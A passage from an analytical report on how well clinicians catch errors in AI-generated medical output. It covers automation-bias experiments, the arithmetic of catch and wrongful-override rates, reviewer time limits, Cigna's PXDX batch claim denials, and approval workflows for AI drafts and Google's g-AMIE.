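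That last step can fail even when everything before it is correct. Suppose an AI recommends a blood thinner for a man's irregular heartbeat and an anti-inflammatory drug for his arthritis, and accurately cites a sound guideline supporting each. Together, the drugs raise the risk of serious bleeding, but a reviewer who compares each sentence with its source will find nothing wrong. The AI's explanation may not help, because it is also model output and need not reflect how the model reached the recommendation.

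The argument is strong, but it proves less than Relins and Birks claim. A reviewer can know what a document should contain without having written it. A doctor who has just seen a patient already knows what happened, and can save time by correcting a draft instead of typing a note. This kind of review can work well. *For the record* cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. Some answers are also easier to confirm than to find. A radiologist may need minutes to find a hairline fracture but only seconds to recognise one that software has marked.

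A doctor who has never met the patient and has no time to read the chart gains most from a summary and is least able to check it. A draft that records what a colleague did but not why is an intermediate case. In the online discussions that Atiku and colleagues studied, a few contributors described having to reconstruct the missing clinical reasoning. The study's evidence on AI documentation came mainly from four threads, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

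### Noticing that the system has begun to fail

Regulators and hospitals expect clinicians to check individual outputs and also to notice when a tool that used to work stops working. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 48 participants would notice such a failure. The abstract describes them all as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced doctors.

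Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, which also appeared on the screen as graphs, and classified each as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its answers so that its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that and zero on the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with graphs from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

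The participants' average accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block of ten to 58.33% in the last. Half of the participants classified each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those first attempts stayed stable throughout, so the sounds had not become noticeably harder.

After the experiment, only 12.5% of participants (six people) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% reported a decline.

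The participants had a substantial clue in how often they disagreed with the AI. A listener who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on two or three of the first ten sounds and on eight of the last ten. But participants never saw the correct answers, so they couldn't tell from a disagreement who was wrong. Many may have blamed themselves. Their confidence in their unaided answers fell before their trust in the AI did, although those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt their own judgement.

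The experiment also tested a popular remedy called cognitive forcing, which makes people think a problem through before they see a machine's answer. Twenty-four participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their classification, while the other 24 saw the AI's answer from the start. The researchers expected forcing to help, but it did not. In the last block, the group that classified first ended with an average accuracy of 52.08%, against 64.58% for the other group. Since the AI was wrong about every sound in that block, anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one.

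The result is better read as a failure to find a benefit in one task than as evidence that forcing does harm. Scores varied so much within each group that a simple t-test on the last-block averages gives a p-value of about 0.09, and the groups did not differ significantly over the experiment as a whole. Schlicker and colleagues also note that forcing may help clinicians keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes extra time, and it leaves a record of how well they do without the AI.

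The design has further limits. Every participant saw the AI get worse in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed, although the steady unaided scores make this less likely. The last block combined an AI that was always wrong with mismatched graphs, so the researchers cannot separate the two effects. Experience made no measurable difference, but with only 11 experienced doctors the study could easily have missed one. Participants also judged isolated sounds in a quiet room. In a clinic they would have had a patient to examine and other test results to consult, but also interruptions and less time. A real fault would probably be subtler than an AI that is wrong ten times in a row.

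In the first experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians decided whether to give a fictitious drug to each of 60 fictitious patients, and saw the outcome after every decision. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

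The participants gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group. The correct rating for both was 50. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians rated it 67.6 for the "high" group and 47.2 for the "low" group.

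The labels may have influenced treatment in a way that made them look correct. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician would have seen about 19 of the 30 "high" patients recover and 14 of the 30 "low" ones, simply because more of the "high" patients got the drug. The physician had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group to discover the error, which few people do in their heads.

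The setting was artificial. The physicians came from an online survey platform and reported their own profession. They also knew nothing about the invented disease, so Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been partly reasonable. But the comparison they failed at is routine for anyone with the pooled records and a spreadsheet. That is a reason to make the people who review logs responsible for detecting system failure.

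### Two criteria of success

Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight may count as successful if the human and the AI together do either better than the AI alone or no worse than the human alone.

Their own experiment shows how much the choice of criterion matters. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants who used it 81%, so human involvement made the results worse. In the other three blocks, the participants beat the AI but did worse than people working without it. If meeting either criterion were enough, the last block would count as a success because the participants were right 58% of the time and the AI was always wrong, but no hospital would accept that result.

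The right comparison depends on the alternative to having doctors and the AI work together. A clinic with no specialist, which would otherwise have to use the AI unreviewed or not at all, needs to know whether adding a reviewer improves on the AI alone. If a clinic's doctors already do the job well, it needs to know whether the AI makes their work worse. A hospital that could use either the AI or its doctors alone should make both comparisons, which requires measuring the AI alone, the doctors alone, and the two together. For some tasks, the AI alone may be the best of the three.

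### The arithmetic of review

The condition for a reviewer to improve on the AI alone, that *ec* must exceed (1 − *e*)*w*, comes from counting the errors left after review. As before, *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate. Out of *N* outputs, the reviewer leaves *Ne*(1 − *c*) of the AI's errors in place and adds *N*(1 − *e*)*w* new ones, which makes a total of

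*N*[*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*].

Without review there would be *Ne*, and comparing the two totals gives the condition.

The table assumes 10,000 outputs, an error rate of 2% and a wrongful override rate of 1%. It compares a reviewer who catches half the errors with one who catches 15.8%, the share of hallucinations that junior clinicians detected in the study Ashoo describes.

| | No review | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 15.8% |
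| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI errors left in place | 200 | 100 | 168 |
| New errors from wrongful overrides | 0 | 98 | 98 |
| Total | 200 | 198 | 266 |

The values are illustrative, and no single study measured them together. If reviewers catch 50% of the AI's errors, review stops helping once they wrongly override more than about 1.02% of its correct outputs. If they catch 15.8%, the limit is about 0.32%, or one in 310.

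Experiments suggest that reviewers may wrongly reject more than 1% of correct recommendations. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians accepted or rejected AI recommendations about fictional patients. They rejected half of the 748 incorrect recommendations and 112 (16.47%) of the 680 correct ones. The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections, but even if all 50 concerned correct recommendations, the participants actively rejected 62 correct ones, or about 9%.

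The heart-sound experiment gives a similar figure. In its first block, the AI's error rate was 10% and the participants' was 18.55%. The participants must therefore have turned at least 9.5% of the AI's correct answers into wrong ones, and more if they caught any of its errors.

Neither figure transfers directly to a clinic. About half of the recommendations in the study by Choudhury and colleagues were wrong by design, and participants learned after each case whether the AI had been right, so they had reason to be suspicious. A clinician who has seen a tool be right for months would probably override it less and catch fewer of its errors, because both rates depend on how readily the reviewer disagrees.

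The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, make the same criticism of hallucination rates, which count an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol alike. If each AI error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful override, the reviewer with the 15.8% catch rate prevents about 316 units of harm by removing 32 errors and causes 98 by adding 98 wrongful overrides. Review is then worthwhile even though the number of errors rises. But if the reviewer mostly catches trivial errors and misses the dangerous ones, the benefit disappears.

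The measure also leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time, any delay to treatment, and any change in the AI. If a fault raises the AI's error rate from 2% to 10%, the reviewer who catches half of the errors now leaves 590 errors in 10,000 outputs, compared with 1,000 without review. By this measure the reviewer is more useful than before the fault, even though patients are exposed to three times as many errors.

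## The information and time a reviewer has

The share of errors a reviewer catches varies with the information and time available. The same doctor may spot a wrong dose when the drug chart is open beside the AI's draft, but miss it when the chart is three clicks away and a dozen patients are waiting. The deploying organisation controls much of the reviewer's information and time because it sets up the screen and draws up the rota.

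### What belongs on the screen

The doctor who checks an AI-drafted discharge summary for a woman with pneumonia needs at least five things in view.

| On the screen | In this case | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The source record | The drug chart, open at the antibiotic | The doctor checks the draft against memory |
| The AI's output | The unedited draft, with each statement linked to its source | Nobody can tell the AI's words from a colleague's |
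| What the AI did not see | A scanned letter about a penicillin allergy | A missing allergy looks like no allergy |
| Its uncertainty | A mark beside a dose taken from a blurred scan | Every sentence looks equally reliable |
| Its known weak points | A note that the tool often expands abbreviations wrongly | The doctor spreads attention evenly |

A list of unread documents is probably the easiest of these to add. It would show the doctor where to look for omissions, though finding them would still not be easy. Showing uncertainty is harder, because a confidence figure helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the outputs marked "90% confident" are correct.

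*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting a tool, including whether its developers studied similar patients, what happens when it is wrong, and who bears the consequences. A doctor can't research these questions for every summary, but the hospital can research them once and put the relevant warnings on the screen.

### Whether explanations help

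Many designers would add an explanation of how the AI reached its answer. Jabbour and colleagues tested such explanations in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half saw explanations with the AI's predictions.

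Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) gives the main results of a study in which researchers deliberately biased some of the AI predictions. Sound predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that harm.

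The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Bone density has no bearing on whether someone has pneumonia, so the highlight exposed the fault and gave a clinician who understood it good reason to discard the prediction. Many presumably did not understand it or did not look at it.

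Highlights may add little even when the AI is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a visual explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

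Language models can give written explanations, which a clinician might find easier to question. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI, while the others saw uncorrected advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
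| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (95% CI 5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw little more than the diagnosis itself. GPT-4 was also right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. This five-point gain in the AI's accuracy may explain much of the 7.2-point difference in accuracy between the two groups of radiologists.

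The researchers tried to separate the two effects. A regression that adjusted for the AI's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But the format had no significant advantage in cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Excluding the other cases left less data, so this analysis could have missed a real benefit.

The result for the ranked list is more worrying. Doctors use such lists to keep alternatives in mind, yet these radiologists usually adopted the first item even when it was wrong. Price had predicted that busy professionals would do this. The 80% figure is based on only seven of the 20 cases, those in which the list's first choice was wrong.

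The layout of an explanation can also affect trust without affecting accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung disease with explanations presented as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. Layout made no significant difference to accuracy, but flowcharts took longest to use and highlighted text earned the most trust. The doctors were right more than 95% of the time even with the less reliable AI, which left little room for any layout to improve accuracy. Still, a hospital that chose its interface by user preference would have picked highlighted text for reasons unrelated to catching errors.

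### A warning light built from AI

If explanations do not reliably expose errors, the screen might instead flag outputs that reviewers should doubt. Qazi and colleagues, who ran the Pakistani trial of AI-trained physicians, tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in language models worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

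The control group saw the recommendations alone. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, beside each recommendation, a rating with a traffic light. The rating was three language models' average confidence in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if that average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was between that accuracy and 100%, and green only at 100%.

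The treatment group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points, so the cue may recover roughly half of that loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different models and physicians, and the true gain could be as small as a point or two. The trial also does not show how much of the effect came from the light and how much from the benchmark figure.

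The traffic light is AI output, so it can also be wrong. According to the registration, the three raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1. The physicians were checking GPT-5.1's recommendations, so the light was not a fully independent opinion.

How much this matters depends on whether the three models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model would give full confidence to 20% of wrong recommendations. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will give full confidence to 8 in every 1,000 wrong recommendations, and those will get a green light. If they always make the same mistakes, 200 in every 1,000 will get one. A green light on a wrong recommendation may be worse than no light, because it gives the reviewer a reason to stop checking.

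The light probably looks better than it is because researchers planted the errors, and the raters had no particular tendency to rate those errors highly. GPT-5.1 seems more likely to give a high rating to a mistake of its own. A harder test would use errors the model made unprompted and report physicians' scores separately for each colour. The trial's registration lists a comparison by colour among its secondary aims.

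The trial also made errors far more common than they should be in a clinic. If half of the outputs are wrong, as in the trial, a light that turns red for 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones would be justified eight times out of nine. If 2% are wrong, 1,000 outputs would produce 16 justified red lights and 98 false ones, so only about one in seven would be justified. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI for sepsis care, that frequent false alarms erode clinicians' trust and make them less responsive.

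### How long each output gets

In the radiology experiment, GPT-4's brief answers averaged 63 words and its step-by-step explanations averaged 189. At about 240 words a minute, a radiologist needs about 16 seconds to read a brief answer and 47 seconds to read a step-by-step explanation.

If an AI system produces 400 outputs a day and a proper check takes three minutes, checking them all takes 20 hours. A single reviewer with five hours has 45 seconds for each output. Reading one step-by-step explanation would use up that time before the reviewer had opened the patient's record.

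The hospital could pay for four such reviewers. If it has only one, that person can check 100 outputs properly, at three minutes each, or all 400 at 45 seconds each. If a three-minute check catches half of the errors, checking a random 100 outputs catches 12.5% of all errors, so the faster check is better only if it catches more than that. A hospital can't know which is better until it has measured its reviewers at both speeds.

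In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as using what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to find undeserved marks. These were small workshops on exam grading, and they are better evidence of how reviewers experience the work than of how many errors they miss.

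Clinical reviewers rarely get five uninterrupted hours. Ten interruptions of six minutes each would cut the time per output from 45 seconds to 36. AHRQ notes that automation bias is a particular risk under time pressure and high workload. Many hospitals buy AI to save clinicians' time, so part of the promised saving comes from time needed for careful checking.

Some interruptions come from the AI itself. Nguyen and colleagues suggest ranking alerts by urgency and suppressing them when staff are already resuscitating the patient. They also describe Sepsis Watch, an early-warning system in which a rapid-response nurse reviews the model's output, so the system doesn't have to interrupt a doctor directly. Patients got antibiotics sooner in hospitals that used this approach, though that association doesn't prove the nurse's review was the cause.

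### Batch denials at Cigna

In an extreme case from health insurance, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which compares the test or treatment on a claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for it. PXDX does not use machine learning, but the doctors still had to sign off a computer's output.

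A former Cigna doctor described approving 50 denials in ten seconds. According to internal records, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Reviewing them would have taken about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but about 6,050 hours, or three years of full-time work, at three minutes each. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared such cases. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records.

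One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was meant to detect a deficiency and had found one. An outside doctor then reviewed his medical record and judged the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor's letter referred to the records, so lack of information does not fully explain that mistake. A slower review can still fail if the reviewer applies a bad criterion.

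Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, that it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them, and that the reviews deny no care because they take place after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients, the company also disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds and states that medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PXDX is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

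Even on Cigna's account, the check was narrow. Comparing a procedure code with a diagnosis code may well take only seconds, but a doctor who does so repeats what the software has just done. That might catch a malfunction, but it would not help a patient who needs the test for a reason the codes leave out.

By August 2026, the California federal court handling the lawsuit had not ruled on whether the doctors' review was adequate. In March 2025 it dismissed the patients' claim for benefits under their insurance plans, along with half of the named plaintiffs, but allowed claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to continue. According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), another plaintiff left in August 2026, leaving two. Later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents.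 The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs apply on 29 October to represent a wider class of patients. The trial is scheduled for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### When disagreeing takes longer than agreeing

Before Cigna used the PXDX software, refusing a claim could cost it a few hundred dollars in nurses' and doctors' time, so it was cheaper to pay many small claims without question. PXDX made refusals cheap, and Cigna began refusing claims it had previously paid. Reviewers' decisions can likewise shift toward whichever choice takes less effort.

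In most clinical systems, accepting an output takes less work than overriding it. The reviewer with 400 outputs and five hours might need 30 seconds to read and accept an output but four minutes to override one, because an override requires a written reason, a corrected record and perhaps a phone call. Accepting everything would take 200 of the 300 minutes. Each override adds three and a half minutes, so the remaining 100 minutes allow 28 overrides, or 7% of the outputs. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, even a reviewer who spots all 40 errors will not have time to correct them all.

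A hospital can make overriding faster by offering a list of common reasons or giving the paperwork to someone else. It could also make accepting slower, for example by having doctors commit to their own answer first, although this form of cognitive forcing did not help in the heart-sound experiment. But if overriding takes only one click, a doctor may dismiss a correct drug-interaction warning without thinking, which raises the wrongful override rate.

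### Measuring the review

A deploying organisation can collect most of the evidence on its reviewers from its own software.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review time | Outputs that someone accepted too fast to have read | An open window does not prove that anyone is reading |
| Edit rate | How much reviewers change the drafts | A change of style counts the same as a corrected dose |
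| Override rate | Sudden shifts, or large differences between reviewers | Right and wrong overrides count alike |
| Planted errors | The catch rate for each type of error | Crude or frequent errors are easier to catch than real ones |

Average review time can hide large differences in how long each output was checked. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each of 350 outputs and almost five minutes on each of the other 50 averages 45 seconds per output. That split might be sensible if the 50 were the risky ones. To find out, the hospital would have to look at the distribution of review times and which outputs got the long checks.

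A useful reviewer and a harmful one can have the same override rate. That rate equals *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*, so it rises with both the catch rate *c* and the wrongful override rate *w*. The earlier reviewer with the 50% catch rate overrode 100 wrong outputs and 98 correct ones out of 10,000. Another might override 32 wrong outputs and 166 correct ones. Both have an override rate of 1.98%, but the first leaves 198 errors and the second 334, compared with 200 if there were no review.

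A hospital can tell these two reviewers apart by planting errors, if it also has experts judge a sample of the overrides to find the wrongful ones. It needs a fair number of planted errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 has an estimated catch rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. With 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. If the hospital added two planted errors a day to the 400 outputs, it would reach 100 in 50 working days and increase the workload by only 0.5%.

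Planting so few errors also keeps the test realistic, since reviewers who expect an error in every batch will look harder than usual. The errors should resemble the tool's real ones in type and subtlety. A test made up only of invented statements would have overstated how well the clinicians in the emergency-department trial catch errors, since they missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. The hospital needs a way to stop a missed test error from reaching a patient, such as attaching it to a fictitious record or having the software withdraw it as soon as the reviewer clicks "accept".

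## Approval before the AI's output takes effect

Approval is the only form of oversight that gives a reviewer the chance to stop every error before it reaches a patient, because no output takes effect until a person accepts it.

Suppose a woman uses her clinic's patient portal, a secure website for messages and test results, to ask whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. Her question goes through five steps.

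1. The AI drafts a reply.
2. The system holds the draft where the patient cannot see it.
3. A named doctor opens the draft next to her message and her medication list.
4. The doctor accepts, edits or rejects it.
5. The system sends the approved text, if there is any, and records the original draft, the final version, the doctor's name and the time.

The hold in step 2 works only if nothing can bypass it. A clinic can test this by leaving drafts for fictitious patients unapproved and checking whether any take effect. Holding back the final document is not always enough, because nurses who can read a draft note before the doctor signs it may act on a wrong dose.

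Approval can also become cosmetic at step 4. Bulk signing, as in Cigna's batch denials, lets a doctor sign dozens of outputs with one click. A large "send" button next to a small "edit" link makes it easiest for a doctor in a hurry to accept the output.

A sign-off can also come too late or too early. A doctor who signs after the patient has read the reply is only reviewing a record of what was sent, however the button is labeled. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reproduces an AI draft about knee and elbow pain that already ended with a line stating that a named person had "reviewed and edited" it. If a doctor sent such a draft unread, the patient would be falsely assured that someone had checked it.

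### Replies to patient messages

Biro and colleagues simulated the approval of AI-drafted replies to patients in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and the researchers checked whether the doctors corrected these before sending the replies.

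On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error in each of the four drafts, and only one doctor addressed all four. The clinical reference service epocrates reports that 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts went out with no edits. Between a fifth and a third must therefore have gone out after a doctor edited them without correcting the error.

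Ninety percent of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy, 75% called them safe to use, and 80% agreed that they reduced cognitive workload. These opinions are poor evidence of safety, given how many errors the same doctors let through.

Twenty doctors and four flawed drafts are too few to establish a general catch rate. The patients were also fictitious, so the doctors could not draw on years of knowing them. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, which gave attentive doctors plenty of chances to become suspicious.

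In ordinary use, doctors seem to reject or rewrite far more of the AI's output. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, doctors in real-world pilots used few of the AI's draft replies and nearly always needed to edit the ones they used. The drafts tended to be longer than doctors' own replies, and measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

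Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI-generated replies with what doctors had written in 146,000 portal conversations. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that the drafts often ran too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. He concludes that they often create more editing work than they save. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that drafts could add editing work in some cases. The caution seems right, because how much a draft differs from a doctor's reply is only a rough guide to how long it takes to edit. A doctor can delete a long, useless paragraph in a second but may need minutes to check one wrong dose.

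### Notes and discharge summaries

Doctors can usually check a note against their own memory as well as the record, as the clinicians in the paediatric emergency trial could. Yesil reports that, at follow-up, the families in the trial understood their child's care equally well whether the discharge document began as an AI draft or a standard template.

Memory is especially useful for what the AI never recorded. AI scribes can miss a patient's facial expression or emotional state unless somebody mentions it aloud, according to a review of 27 studies cited in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026). Comparing the note with the transcript will not reveal such a gap, because the transcript has it too. Only the clinician who was in the room can fill it, and a clinician who approves 30 notes at the end of the day may no longer remember which patient looked frightened. (The article's author,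 the GP Tim Cooper, works for the scribe company Heidi. He declares the interest and argues that almost nobody has trained clinicians to do this reading.)

GPs' own accounts suggest that they review notes in very different ways. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British GPs who use scribes, 44% reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, 41% said they corrected nearly every note, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. The GPs who corrected few notes may have better tools or may be reading less carefully, and the survey results don't show which.

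The time that drafts save varies even more.

| Setting | Without AI | With AI, including review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency discharge notes, South Korea | 69.5 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Rehabilitation discharge summaries, Japan | 23 minutes | 10 minutes |

The Korean figures come from *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, in which Song, Park and colleagues tested their tool with six emergency physicians. The physicians' edited notes scored slightly lower for correctness and completeness than the AI's raw drafts. Shortening a draft may well make it less complete without harming anyone, but the lower correctness score is harder to dismiss as harmless.

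The Japanese figures come from Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*. Therapists at a Kyoto hospital timed themselves on 16 summaries before they had the tool and 22 afterwards, and the later times included checking and correcting the AI's draft. Nakano and Imura also compared 11 of the AI's drafts with the patients' records and found 19 hallucinations and one omission. They classed ten of the hallucinations as major, meaning they could cause problems in managing the patient if nobody corrected them.

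The drafts average almost one major error each, so much of the tool's safety depends on what therapists do in those ten minutes. The error counts cover only the drafts before correction. To know whether ten minutes is enough, the hospital would need the same counts for the approved summaries.

### Approving a consultation the doctor did not attend

Google has tested approval on a much larger task. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of AMIE, the company's experimental system for diagnostic conversations. This version interviews a patient by text chat but must not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment. It then writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient explaining the likely diagnosis and next steps. A primary care doctor reviews both later, and the patient receives the message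 only if the doctor approves it.

An AI's replies in a conversation are harder to hold for approval than a document, because the AI is already talking to the patient. A patient who asks "could this be cancer?" may get an answer before any doctor has seen the case. g-AMIE therefore has a second AI component that checks each reply for individual medical advice and revises it if necessary. Independent raters judged that g-AMIE had avoided giving such advice in 90% of consultations, and they found no reply that definitely gave it. In one borderline case, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings.

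The reviewing doctor works on a single screen, the "clinician cockpit", with the full transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The doctor can edit the note and message, and must then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. This is close to the five-step procedure, because the source is next to the draft and the doctor cannot finish without making a decision.

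The researchers tested the system in 60 scenarios with actors playing patients. For comparison, 20 early-career primary care doctors and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same restrictions. Twenty doctors with more experience reviewed the results without knowing who or what had conducted each interview.

| | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
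| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Important warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Final decision rated good | 50.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that doctors usually diagnose while they interview, and that nobody had trained these participants to interview by text while withholding advice. An AI system also graded the diagnoses, though physicians' ratings showed the same overall pattern.

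The reviewers' contribution is harder to see. Their edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. They withheld only four messages, although g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was wrong in about 11 scenarios. The plan may still have been safe in some of those scenarios, since a wrong leading diagnosis can still lead to the right test. But independent physicians rated the final decision as good in only half of the cases, and their usual complaint was that the reviewer had not edited the note appropriately.

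Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the reviewers and the raters had different purposes in mind. Some reviewers edited for billing or for the next doctor, and many cut g-AMIE's long justifications, which a rater might have wanted to keep. Reviewers also often added urgent referrals or missing tests, and they consistently corrected details g-AMIE had made up. The diagnosis scores would not show these improvements. The review therefore had some value, but it failed to improve the diagnoses, which is probably what most patients would assume it was for.

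Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took doctors about 40% less time than conducting full consultations by text. That comparison relies on consultation times from an earlier study. The reviewers also found the work mentally demanding.

### How the three uses differ

| | Message replies | Notes and summaries | Diagnostic conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical error | Wrong or missing advice | Invented, omitted or misread detail | Wrong diagnosis, missed urgency, question never asked |
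| Can the clinic undo it? | Only until the patient acts | Usually, if someone notices before others copy it | A test, yes; a delayed emergency, often not |
| Doctor's time saved | Inconsistent | From about 40 seconds to 13 minutes | About 40%, in simulation |

The length of an AI's output is a poor guide to how strictly it should be held for approval. A three-line reply that tells a patient to keep taking a harmful drug may do damage within hours. A mistake in a ten-page summary may cause no harm until another doctor relies on it. That delay gives the hospital time to correct the mistake, but it also gives staff time to copy it into other documents.

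Having g-AMIE interview the patient saves the doctor a lot of time. But a reviewer who reads only the transcript may not notice a question that g-AMIE failed to ask. g-AMIE missed more than a third of the warning symptoms on the examiners' lists, though good doctors do not ask about every such symptom either. Reviewers said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient. A phone call might supply the missing information, but it would use up some of the time saved.

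Waiting for approval also delays the patient's care. The delay hardly matters for a sore elbow, but it could be dangerous for someone who needs a hospital bed today, especially if nobody answers the request.

### When checking costs as much as writing

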